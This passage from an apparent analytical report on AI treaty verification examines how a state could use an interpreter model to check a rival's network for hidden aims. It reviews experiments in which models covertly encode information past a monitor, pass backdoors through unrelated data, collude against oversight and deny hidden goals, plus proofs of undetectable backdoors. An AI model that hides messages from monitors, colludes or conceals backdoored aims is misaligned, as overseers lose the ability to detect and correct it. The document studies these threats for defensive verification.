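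A language model handled each application in two steps. It first rewrote the application without stating the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text. A separate model, the monitor, penalised any mention of nationality in that text. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow indicated the correct decision 70 percent of the time, while nationality indicated it every time. The model could therefore score better by conveying nationality in the rewritten text without the monitor detecting it.

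Ordinary reinforcement learning gave the rewriting step credit for the reward from the later decision. Over five training runs, models trained this way scored higher than they could have without using nationality, yet the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, the models' scores fell sharply, which confirmed that their decisions depended on nationality.

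Myopic optimisation kept the same rewards but trained the rewriting step only on its own immediate reward. These models scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference to their scores.

A hidden message earns reward only when someone uses it later, so training that ignores later reward does not encourage a model to develop a code. This supports myopic training for State A's interpreter. But the experiment is about how a code forms, and an interpreter could already have one from its base model. Myopic training would remove that code only if using it lowered the interpreter's score on State A's tests. The sender and receiver in the experiment were also the same model at two different steps, trained together. In a real inspection, State B trains the sender, and State A cannot make State B train it myopically.

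### Subliminal learning

Related models can pass traits to each other through data that seems unrelated to those traits. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. In their experiment, a "teacher" model that preferred owls generated lists of numbers, and a "student" that started from the same base model came to share the preference after training on the lists. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preference did not transfer when the teacher and student had different base models, for example from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

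The effect can be large. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with wolves, using 10,000 lists. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers about favourite animals, and one student in 97.9 percent. However, this student had seen the same opening instruction throughout training, and when the researchers replaced it with a different one, the student mentioned wolves in only 0.9 percent of answers.

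A simplified calculation shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher's trait is a small change Δ to them. On any input, even a list of numbers, this shifts the teacher's output by about JΔ, where J records how sensitive the output is to each weight. If training reduces the squared difference between the two outputs, one step changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. To see whether that step goes towards the trait, we multiply it by Δ:

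Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

The result can't be negative, so the student moves towards the trait whenever the trait affects the output at all, whatever the data are about. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so this guarantee doesn't hold.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that an instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in a consistent direction, and that training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations in a similar direction. Undoing that shift removed more than half of the behaviour the student had picked up. The same direction affects the model's favourite animal and, as a side effect, the numbers it writes, but the side effect differs from model to model. Directions from an OLMo model worsened predictions of a Qwen model's numbers.

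*Beyond Owls* extends the finding to backdoors. A teacher learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students trained only on number lists, with no names or French, yet they answered in French on 23.5 percent of prompts with women's names, compared with 95.5 percent for the teachers. The students never did so on other prompts. A trigger with a fixed response is a convention that even a goalless interpreter could follow, so this result should concern State A most.

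But the transfer was unreliable. Students ranged from 15 to 39 percent, even though they learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. A student that saw only the numbers needed 4.5 million lists and peaked at 17 percent. Dubiński and colleagues also tried to pass on skill at counting letters. Accuracy rose from 27.3 to 59.8 percent in the best student that shared the teacher's base model. A student with a different base model scored 9.5 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for one that learned from an ordinary teacher.

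Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much the teacher and student need to share. They compared students of biased teachers with controls, whose teachers had no bias. For small models that learned from number lists, the table shows how often a student beat every control and the median gain in those runs.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
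|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared base is therefore not necessary, but the effect is much weaker without one. The advantage of a shared base largely disappeared when students learned from the teacher's probabilities. In 13 of 30 pairings, a teacher built on a different model passed on more of the preference than a teacher built on the student's own base. Some of that signal was hardly hidden, because the probabilities included the ones for animal names. In one pairing of different models, almost nothing transferred once the researchers removed the names.

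Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights, but not when training changed all the weights. Tang and colleagues found it under full training in one small model. The disagreement matters less for activation oracles because developers train them with LoRA.

### Whether State A should use a related interpreter

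The students in these experiments acquired a trait by training on thousands of examples, not by reading them. If State A fixes its interpreter's weights before the inspection, the interpreter can't learn a new convention from the network's activations. The danger arises during the interpreter's own training, if State A starts from State B's base model and trains it on material that State B's models produced. State A can avoid this by writing the training questions and answers itself, or by generating them with an unrelated model.

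Scrambling suspicious data is a less reliable precaution. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal. But Tang and colleagues made lists that preserved only how often the teacher's numbers appeared. These lists still produced 40 to 92 percent of the original effect in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models.

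State A could also check the interpreter after training. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports a way to identify acquired traits from the changes in a student's weights, without using the training data or training another interpreter. This comparison needs only the base model and the weights from before and after training, and State A would have those weights.

A related interpreter does have an advantage in accuracy. In one test, the oracle that Karvonen and colleagues built from the same base model as the inspected models recovered 21 percent of the secret words, while the best earlier interpretability method recovered 4 percent. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models generally explained a Llama model's internal features better when their own activations were more similar to its own. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026)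 found that models' explanations of their own answers predicted their behaviour better than explanations from other model families did. That study used written explanations rather than readings of activations, so it is weaker evidence for State A.

Being similar to a network helps an interpreter read it, but may also give the interpreter the same blind spots. If the base model they share represents some aim poorly, both might inherit that weakness. Training the interpreter on the network's own activations can also teach it to omit more, as Bersia and Gaintseva found with oracles that learned not to report a secret word.

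Karvonen and colleagues did not test oracles from unrelated bases, so it isn't clear how much accuracy State A would lose by using one. Suppose ordinary errors make a related interpreter miss 10 percent of hidden aims and an unrelated one miss 20 percent. Suppose also that a shared fault hides the aim completely from the related interpreter with probability s. It then misses

s + 0.1(1 − s)

of hidden aims, which exceeds 20 percent once s is above about 11 percent. State A could avoid this choice by using both. If their errors are independent, both would miss the aim only 4 percent of the time even at that value of s. The cost is more false alarms, since State A would have to investigate whenever either interpreter answered "yes".

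### Codes that both systems might find obvious

An interpreter and a network might settle on the same code without any contact, particularly if their training was similar. In the same way, people who lose each other in a city may both go to the main railway station without having agreed to meet there. The economist Thomas Schelling studied such choices, now called focal points.

A hidden signal can work as a message only if the interpreter is looking for one. An interpreter that seeks reward might look, but a pure predictor has no reason to. A predictor would respond only if the signal already happened to make it answer "no", and the signal would then be a misleading input rather than a message.

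A sender can find such patterns by trial and error. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a second model with fixed weights make the decision from the rewritten text. They rewarded the first model immediately for how well that decision turned out. The first model quickly learned to convey nationality in a way that influenced the second, even though its training was still myopic and nobody had trained the second model to receive a message.

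Myopic training therefore isn't enough if the immediate reward depends on what happens next, which consequence-invariant training forbids.

The first model also needed repeated feedback on how the second responded. State A can prevent State B's network from getting this feedback by choosing its interpreter last, unless State B guesses the choice and practises on a similar one. Evidence that two systems can come to share a code without practice or contact is harder to find. Farquhar and colleagues note that earlier experiments on hidden messages generally suggested the scheme to the models or used a non-standard mixture of training methods.

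### Detecting collusion from several models' activations

State A could also look for signs of collusion inside the systems. Rose and colleagues had committees of four AI agents make a series of decisions. In half of the runs, some members had agreed in private to push through a worse option. The researchers used these runs to find a direction d in the activations that separated colluders from honest members. An agent with activations z gets the score s = z · d, and a higher score means its activations look more like a colluder's.

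The score of a single agent may not be enough, so the researchers tested several ways of combining them. One takes the average of the two highest scores and subtracts the average of the two lowest:

S = (s₁ + s₂)/2 − (s₃ + s₄)/2

They then applied the detectors to new tasks without retraining them and measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen colluding run a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

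In a card game where one agent secretly passed information to another, the best activation-based detector for each of four models scored between 0.99 and 1.00. Claude Sonnet, which read only the agents' conversation, caught 11 of 20 colluding runs even after seeing examples of collusion from the committee task. The detectors' result is strong, but the game provided only 20 honest runs for comparison. A single false alarm would have been a 5 percent rate, so the experiment provides little evidence about lower rates.

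Detection was harder in tasks such as sabotaging a code review or slanting the news. For one large Llama model, the best method caught 38 percent of colluding runs with a 1 percent false alarm rate. If one inspection in 100 involved collusion, an alarm from this detector would raise the probability of collusion from 1 percent to about 28 percent, which is well worth investigating. Without an alarm, the probability would fall only to about 0.6 percent, so State A would learn very little.

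Those agents had instructions to collude. Rose and colleagues also tested pairs of agents without such instructions, which sometimes approved each other's work even though a software fault prevented them from checking it properly. Three of the five detection methods did no better than chance on this case, and the best scored 0.73. Only 2 of 229 colluding rounds contained any written reasoning about collusion. The researchers could not tell whether the agents had colluded deliberately or shown poor judgement, so it is unclear what the detectors should have found.

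An interpreter that follows a trained-in convention would also be a difficult case, because it might answer "no" without any of the internal signs of an agent that knows it is colluding. State A also has only one interpreter and one network, with no honest committee members to compare them with. State A could partly make up for this by recording the interpreter's activations when it reads networks that State A knows are harmless.

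Rose and colleagues suggest combining evidence from repeated interactions, although they have not yet tested this on a large scale. State A would start with W₀ = 1 and update it after each inspection:

Wₜ = Eₜ × Wₜ₋₁

Here Eₜ measures how suspicious the latest inspection looked, on a scale that averages at most 1 when there is no collusion. If State A raises an alarm only when W reaches 1/α, its chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, however many inspections it runs. If α is 1 percent, W has to reach 100, which would take seven inspections if each one doubled W. But a signal with a rare trigger might not appear in any of those seven.

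## When the inspected state built both systems

State A may be unable to build an interpreter good enough to read State B's network. An interpreter tends to work best when it is closely related to the model it reads, and State B owns the base model, so State B might offer to supply the interpreter too.

The third premise of the argument against collusion was that State A can know its interpreter ignores the future. If State B built the interpreter, State A has only State B's word for this. Even if the claim were true, it would no longer protect State A, because an interpreter with no goals will still give any false answer that State B has built into it. The relevant goals are State B's, and states have many long-term goals. The proof for Scientist AI doesn't cover this case because it assumes that nobody has engineered the data.

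### Using one interpreter to check another

State A could have a second AI system read the interpreter's weights and report whether it is short-sighted and free of backdoors. But this second system is also an interpreter, so State A would need a third to check that the second was trustworthy, and so on without end.

Adding more tools, each checking the one before it, doesn't help State A if State B built them all. Suppose State A puts the chance of sabotage at 10 percent, and assumes that State B would sabotage either all of its tools or none. The second tool will clear the first in both cases, either because there is nothing to find or because State B built it to do so. State A should therefore still put the chance at 10 percent after seeing that result.

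*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) described this problem in compilers, long before neural networks could interpret each other. A compiler turns human-readable source code into the machine code that a computer runs. Thompson altered one so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, the result also accepted a password he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he made a second alteration that inserted both changes whenever the compiler compiled a new version of itself. He then removed both from the source. The login program still accepted his password, even though neither change appeared in any source code.

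Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and that no amount of reading source code changes this. He suggested that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more, but this doesn't help rival states. A neural network is even harder to check, because the nearest thing it has to source code is its training program and data. State B could hand over a clean training program with weights that were produced some other way.

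Nuclear inspectors have taken Thompson's point into account. Geelhood's (2001) guidelines for authenticating inspection equipment call for the source code, the build instructions and copies of the compilers. An annotated edition of Thompson's lecture mentions a countermeasure from a later PhD dissertation. The central idea is to rebuild the compiler with a second, unrelated compiler and check that the results match, so that a saboteur would have to corrupt both compilers.

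State A could try something similar by repeating State B's training run on its own computers and comparing the weights. It would need the exact data, software settings and random numbers, and the weights may still differ slightly because different chips round numbers differently. A match would show that the weights came from that training run, but it would not rule out sabotage in the data or the base model, since both runs would use the same ones.

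The regress stops only when State A reaches something it can trust without another interpreter. That could be a tool it made itself, or one simple enough for its engineers to check by hand.

### Backdoors that examiners cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some networks can contain a backdoor that State A would not find, however carefully it looked. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier is as accurate as promised, but the company keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can get any application approved by changing it slightly.

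One of their proofs shows that examiners who can query a classifier but can't look inside it, and who have a realistic amount of computing power, can't find even one input on which the original and the altered classifier differ. The proof covers any classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. If State B kept its interpreter in a sealed box and invited State A to test it, a perfect score would therefore be no evidence against a backdoor of this kind.

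The other main result is about examiners who have everything, including the weights and the training data. The proofs cover only two simple kinds of network. The first learns from a fixed set of random wave-like functions of the input, and the second has a single hidden layer with random weights. The proof for the first assumes that no practical computer can solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and the proof for the second assumes the same about finding a faint pattern in noisy data. The saboteur follows the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and interferes only with the random numbers.

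Goldwasser and colleagues also considered how a buyer could make a backdoor harmless without finding it:

- The buyer could train the network a little further, but their first kind of backdoor can survive this.
- Adding random noise to every input can help if the buyer knows how large the saboteur's changes are. A saboteur who knows about the noise can plan for it.
- The builder could prove that it ran the agreed training method with honest random numbers. This costs considerably more than the training itself, and is much harder to arrange when the buyer also depends on the builder's expertise.

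State A would be in that last position if it had turned to State B because it lacked the skill to build an interpreter.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extended the result to deeper networks in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They proved that a builder can plant a backdoor so well hidden that even unlimited computing power would hardly help an examiner detect it. The backdoor's key lets the builder find very different inputs to which the network responds almost identically. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can do this efficiently. State B might use such a key to make suspicious activations look like harmless ones.

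The proof holds under three conditions. The network's first layer must be a fixed random one that compresses n numbers into a much smaller number m. The later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The statistical difference between honest and backdoored networks is then about

√(m/n)

leaving out constants and slowly growing factors. If n is 10,000 times m, this is about 0.01. An examiner who received one network, with even odds that it had a backdoor, would then guess correctly at most 50.5 percent of the time.

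Today's activation oracles don't meet these conditions. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, work from 2024 covers some language models but relies on cryptographic tools that are far too slow for practical use, and even the honest versions of those models have to contain scrambled circuits. They add that in one of the 2022 constructions, somebody without the key could do better than the builder. So nobody has proved that State B could hide a backdoor in an ordinary activation oracle from an examiner who has all its weights. But State A would need proof that its examination would find any backdoor, and it doesn't have that either.

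Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, found a more encouraging result for one type of sabotage. Suppose the saboteur can influence training only by choosing the labels on some of the examples. Training then has to learn the trigger from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. If the backdoor misses 5 percent of triggers and fires on 1 percent of other inputs, and half of the inputs contain the trigger, the defender's copy is wrong at a rate of only

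0.05 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 3 percent

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The backdoor worked when its trigger was learnable, but the defender could then reconstruct it. When the trigger depended on a secret too hard to learn, the backdoor did not work at all.

This could help State A if it trained the interpreter itself and State B had only labelled some of the data. Even then, State A would need examples of the trigger, and State B has no reason to use it before the real inspection. The result doesn't apply if State B trained the interpreter, because State B could then set the weights directly or interfere with the random numbers.

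*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. The method depends on the pattern of the true answers. In a simple case, the true answers follow a linear rule f. The user can pick a random r, ask for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtract to get f(x). Neither input looks like x, so a trigger in x has no effect. Nobody knows of a comparable rule for whether a network has a hidden aim, and adding random numbers to its activations would usually produce activations that no network had computed.

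### Lessons from nuclear warhead inspection

Arms-control engineers have spent decades on equipment that two rivals must both trust. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) separates two tasks. The host certifies the equipment by making sure it will not reveal secrets about the warhead. The inspectors authenticate it by gaining confidence that its readings are true. Either task is fairly easy alone, but the two conflict because each side wants to be the last to examine the equipment in private.

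An information barrier protects the host. A working paper published by the United Nations (2010) describes it as a device that compares measurements with set criteria and shows only pass or fail. For example, a green light might mean that a container holds more than an agreed mass of plutonium, but the inspectors never see the mass itself.

State B would want the same protection for its network. A single yes-or-no answer can reveal at most one bit, while a network with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each contains 128 billion bits, so nobody could steal the weights through a few answers. A written explanation is riskier because State A could have trained its interpreter to hide thousands of bits in a few hundred ordinary-looking words. State B might therefore refuse to let natural-language explanations out of the building, although State A's experts would want to read them when investigating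 an alarm.

An information barrier also hides the evidence inspectors would use to tell whether the equipment works. In *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020) reported that nobody had yet authenticated an information barrier. The United States had once certified one for use on a classified object in front of Russian visitors, but the visitors had no way to authenticate it.

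Glaser and colleagues responded by making the equipment simpler. Their prototype uses a type of processor from the 1970s and stores the secret reference measurement, just 12 numbers, on a punched card. An interpreter contains billions of numbers, and nothing as simple as the prototype could read a large network. MacArthur and colleagues also advise each side not to let the other add "black boxes", meaning parts that the first side does not fully understand. Any large neural network would break that rule, whoever built it.

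### Random selection and its limit

Inspectors who can't examine the equipment they use may be able to examine an identical copy. *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, by MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, describes a procedure in which the host presents several copies. The inspectors choose one at random for the inspection and another to take home, where they have the time and freedom to take it apart.

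Suppose State B supplies 20 sealed units, each a computer with the interpreter installed. State A uses one and dismantles another. If k units have a flaw, and dismantling a flawed unit reveals the flaw with probability r, the chance that State A uses a flawed unit without finding out is

(k/20) × (1 − r(k − 1)/19)

| Flawed units | Undetected flaw in the unit State A uses, if dismantling always reveals it | The same, if dismantling never reveals it |
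|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 26% | 50% |
| 19 | 5% | 95% |
| 20 | 0% | 100% |

When State A can recognise the flaw, State B has at most a 26 percent chance of getting a flawed unit into use undetected, and to get that chance it must accept a 50 percent risk that the dismantled unit exposes it. Random selection is therefore a deterrent in this case. When State A can't recognise the flaw, State B's best strategy is to put it in all 20 units. State A could then dismantle 19 of them, find nothing, and still use a flawed one. The undetectable backdoors described by Goldwasser and colleagues would be flaws of this kind in the networks their proofs cover.

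MacArthur and colleagues make the same point more generally. Random selection moves the examination to a better time and place, but the inspectors must still be able to carry it out. They must also ensure that neither copy changes after the selection, which is difficult when the equipment is in a building the host controls.

Part of this is easier for an interpreter, because digital fingerprints would show whether the unit in use holds the same weights as the dismantled one. But if every unit holds the same weights, any flaw in those weights is in every unit. Random selection can therefore protect State A against tampering with individual computers, but not against a flaw in the interpreter's weights.

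Random choice is more useful when the host can cheat only by guessing it. *Nuclear Science*, in Princeton Alumni Weekly, describes a proposal in which the host loads neutron detectors in advance with the negative of the pattern it expects. Just before the test, the inspector decides at random which detector will measure the host's warhead and which will measure a reference warhead. A host that loaded the detectors differently to hide a fake warhead would have to guess which one would measure it. State B doesn't have to guess, because its backdoor works in whichever unit State A chooses.

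### Four ways to supply the interpreter

State B doesn't have to be the builder. The table compares the possible arrangements.

| Who builds the interpreter | Who must trust whom | Which secrets could leak |
|---|---|---|
| State B | State A must trust State B's interpreter to report the truth | Very few, since the tool never leaves State B's control |
| State A | State B must trust State A's interpreter to send out only the agreed answer | Details of State B's network, and State A's methods if State B examines the tool first |
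| Both together | Each must trust that the other has planted nothing in the design, data or chips | Both sides' methods, including exactly what State B's network has to pass |
| Each brings its own | Neither relies on the other's interpreter, but both rely on the computers that run them | Details of State B's network, and both sides' methods if they examine each other's tools |

In a 2010 British-Norwegian exercise, the host supplied and operated the equipment for security reasons but agreed to random selection, according to a UK government presentation (2012). The same arrangement with an interpreter would leave State A exposed to any flaw it could not recognise.

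State A can be much more confident of the answer if it builds the interpreter itself. International nuclear inspectors generally design their own instruments and give the host a chance to certify them. State B would insist on the same chance, and would learn how the interpreter works. If State B had already committed to its network's weights, it could not use this knowledge in the present inspection, but it could train its next network to pass. State A also needs its own base model, because an interpreter built on State B's could inherit that model's faults.

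MacArthur and colleagues favour building the equipment together. Both sides develop the design and receive identical copies. The host certifies several units, the inspectors choose one at random, and both sides test it together before using it. For an interpreter, the two states could also share control of the random numbers used in training. Each would commit to a secret number, then both would reveal their numbers and combine them. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random. This would block sabotage that relies only on the random numbers, but the states would still have to agree on the data, the training program and the computers.

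Cooperation of this sort can be hard even between allies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* describes an American-British exercise in 2010 and 2011 in which friction soon developed between the teams playing host and monitor. The monitors had not expected to need to justify their authentication tasks.

When each side brings its own interpreter, the result depends on how their answers are combined. Suppose State A's interpreter misses 10 percent of hidden aims and State B's always answers "no". If either alarm is enough to block deployment, they still miss 10 percent. If both must raise an alarm, they miss everything, so State B can veto any finding. State B would object to the first rule because State A could block a harmless network by building an interpreter that always answered "yes". The two sides could agree that an alarm from either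 interpreter only triggers further tests, which both can observe. State B's interpreter would then be useful mainly for disputing false alarms.

### What studies of AI treaties recommend

Research on AI treaties mostly concerns how a state could confirm which models, data and code its rival is using. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat this as the common core of the problem, since a state that knows which model is running can test it. They propose six largely independent layers of verification, some of which use devices both sides have vetted or small computing clusters both sides physically secure. They list untrusted suppliers as a severe problem for checks that rely on the AI chips themselves. Much of the technology does not yet exist or has not been tested against determined cheating.

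State A's interpreter could run on a shared cluster, but the cluster's chips raise Thompson's problem again. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that both sides would need confidence that none of the many companies in the supply chain had introduced a weakness. Open-source processors are easier to inspect but far slower. Creating a data centre that both sides trust might take years of collaboration, though several layers of ordinary security might be enough even with insecure chips. A purely mathematical proof would confirm a result without revealing the network, but it is too inefficient at this scale, according to earlier work described in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). That earlier work also proposed a neutral cluster.

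The two states could instead ask a third party to build the interpreter. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) considers it extremely difficult to find or create one that all the major powers would trust. It proposes adding mechanisms to AI chips to play this role, but someone would have to build those mechanisms too.

Joint research on verification looks more achievable than a joint inspection. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies verification as one of the areas best suited to cooperation between rivals, but warns that a participant could place backdoors in jointly developed infrastructure. It cites the Open Skies Treaty, under which states fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. The observed state may inspect the aircraft and its sensors before the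 flight, or supply its own aircraft. This compromise worked partly because experts can check a camera's resolution, but they have no comparable way to measure an interpreter's honesty.

Such work has some support in both the United States and China. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. In China, Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* calls for scientists from both countries and elsewhere to develop independent checks that do not expose model weights or trade secrets. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) also presents verification as a way to make more cooperation possible on risks that cross borders.

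Past treaties offer some guidance on who should do the inspecting. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms-control agreements from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95 percent of cases. Inspectors came from an institution in 47 percent of multilateral cases and about 5 percent of bilateral ones. For a multilateral AI treaty, the paper recommends a new inspectorate, partly because states would find it harder to dismiss its findings as political.

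If State A and State B followed this pattern, they would probably inspect each other. Each would host one inspection and conduct the next, giving both a reason for restraint. MacArthur and colleagues expect this to discourage a host from exploiting its position. But an undetectable backdoor weakens that restraint, because a state that doesn't expect its rival to find the backdoor has no reason to fear retaliation. The treaty record also shows only what states accepted, and most of the equipment in those inspections was far simpler than a neural network.

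An institution would have to solve the same technical problem. Its staff could train an interpreter from scratch, without either state's base model, but they would need the money and talent. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that international inspectors earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

Several of the layers that Baker and colleagues describe, including whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, depend on people instead of devices. These could help State A detect sabotage because they don't require another trusted interpreter. Their value depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. If 50 engineers knew about a backdoor and each had an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it, State A would have about a 64 percent chance of hearing of it. If only five engineers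 knew, the chance would be about 10 percent.

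## What an interpreter limited to one task fails to detect

Whoever builds the interpreter, both states can check it more easily if it answers only one question, such as whether the network would help anyone seize power. State A's engineers can plant that aim in hundreds of test networks and count the interpreter's mistakes. State B also has less to worry about, since a yes or no reveals almost nothing about its network.

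An interpreter built to detect one aim will report nothing about any other. If State B's network favours State B's companies whenever it drafts a contract, the interpreter can truthfully answer "no" to the one question it was built to answer, and State A will let the deployment go ahead. Favouring those companies is an unanticipated objective, an aim that the interpreter's designers did not think to look for.

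### A fixed list or open questions

State A could ask about more aims. Suppose its list covers 80 percent of the aims that State B's network is likely to have, and the interpreter detects 95 percent of the aims on the list. It then finds

0.80 × 0.95 = 76 percent

of hidden aims. Most of the misses come from gaps in the list, so even a perfect interpreter would find only 80 percent.

The calculation assumes that State B doesn't know the list. If State B's engineers do, they can pick an aim outside it, and State A's chance of finding that aim falls from 76 percent to zero, even though the interpreter's test results stay the same. If State A thinks there is an even chance that State B has seen the list, it should expect to find 38 percent of the aims that State B deliberately hides. Building the interpreter jointly helps both sides trust it, but it would also show State B the list.

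The alternative is to ask open questions, such as what the network is trying to achieve and whom it would favour in a dispute. An interpreter that can answer anything has no fixed list to avoid, but it has many more chances to be wrong. If State A asks 1,000 questions about a harmless network, and each has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, it should expect

1,000 × 0.01 = 10 false alarms

If the errors are independent, only about one harmless network in 23,000 would raise no alarms. State A therefore can't block deployment at the first alarm. Even if the network has a hidden aim and one question exposes it, about 10 of the 11 alarms will be false. To limit false alarms to one harmless network in 100, State A would need an error rate of about one in 100,000 per question.

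Asking the same question repeatedly and keeping only consistent answers can remove many false answers, but it also removes true ones. Bauer and colleagues had an oracle guess a model's secret word ten times and kept the answer only if at least eight guesses agreed. The share of correct answers rose from 46.6 to 94.3 percent, but only 19.4 percent of the cases still had an answer. At those rates, in 1,000 cases the filter would cut wrong answers from 534 to 11 and right answers from 466 to 183.

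Giving the interpreter a list of possible aims makes it more accurate on the aims listed. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, 2026) compared five ways to estimate an oracle's confidence, using four oracles and the same kind of secret-word test. When the auditor could list the possible words, scoring each word directly was more accurate on every oracle, and the scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other method. Asking the oracle to state its confidence gave no useful signal. But if the secret word isn't on the list, a wrong word gets the highest score.

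### Varied training and specialised training

Activation oracles offer some evidence that an interpreter can answer questions it was not trained on. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs on simple tasks, none of which involved a model concealing something, and then used them to audit four groups of models. The first group hinted at a secret word, and the second tailored its answers to the user's gender while denying that it knew the user's gender. The third followed coded instructions that it would not reveal, and the fourth had learned to give harmful advice.

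The oracles matched or beat earlier tools for reading a model's internals on all four audits. On three, they also did at least as well as the best method overall, including those that only talk to the model. The gain was sometimes small, as on the coded instructions, where the oracle was right 59 percent of the time and the best earlier tool 52 percent. But researchers had tuned the earlier tools by hand for each secret, while the oracle needed only one direct question.

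The fourth audit comes closest to a search for an unanticipated objective. Karvonen and colleagues used models trained to give bad medical advice, give risky financial advice or encourage risk-taking in extreme sports. They subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's, gave the oracle the difference and asked it to describe what was happening in the text. An AI auditor used the answers to form a theory about the model and scored 2 out of 5 on average, the score for identifying the subject of the harmful training. A higher score required noticing that something was wrong with the model, but the altered models mostly behaved well on other subjects, so there may have been little more to find. State A might similarly learn that State B had changed how its network handles finance, without learning that the advice was bad. It would also need the original network for comparison.

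In 10 of 12 combinations of model and test, the oracle did best when its training included all three kinds of task. Karvonen and colleagues also compared two oracles trained on 400,000 examples each. The one with the more varied mixture did better on most tests, even though it saw fewer examples of questions and answers. An oracle trained on only one kind of task could also do well, but it was more sensitive to its training settings. It scored 91 percent on the gender audit with the best learning rate and 65 percent with the second best. State A could find the best setting only by testing the oracle on secrets that State A already knew.

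Specialised training can do harm. Bersia and Gaintseva trained their oracles on the same tasks and varied only the source of the activations, yet the specialists often missed the very word that was present throughout their training. The gap remained when Bersia and Gaintseva also accepted clear hints and associated words as correct. In the clearest case, the general oracle succeeded 99 percent of the time, oracles trained on a different secret 86 percent, and oracles trained on the same secret 51 percent. The specialists were often confident when they gave a wrong word, so State A could not rely on low confidence as a warning. If it tested the "leaf" specialist only on other words, it could easily conclude that the oracle worked well.

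If State A only wants one narrow question answered, it may not need an oracle. It may be able to use a probe, a small classifier that looks for one property in a network's activations. Bauer and colleagues found that even oracles given extra training on specific tasks consistently failed to beat simple probes.

### Asking a network whether it told the truth

An interpreter that answers only one fixed question can still cover many aims if the question is about honesty. State A could ask State B's network whether it has a certain aim and, if the network denies it, have the interpreter judge whether the denial is true.

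*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight models that each pursued a hidden goal and denied having it. One invented citations when answering questions about AI safety. The researchers asked each model about its own goal and about goals it didn't have, which gave them false and true denials to compare. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data, labelled by whether the model had said something it believed to be false. They also gave an activation oracle the models' activations and asked it whether the assistant had responded truthfully. As a baseline, they asked each model the same question and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting a lie and denying one.

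| | Activation oracle | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median AUROC | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Median share of lies caught, with at most 2% false alarms | 43% | 40% | 39% |
| Same measure, easiest model | 99% | 94% | 89% |
| Same measure, hardest model | 6% | 5% | 6% |

The comparison favours the oracle, which read all 64 layers of the model while the probe read six. All three methods usually rank a lie above an honest denial, but they miss more than half of the lies when State A can tolerate few false alarms.

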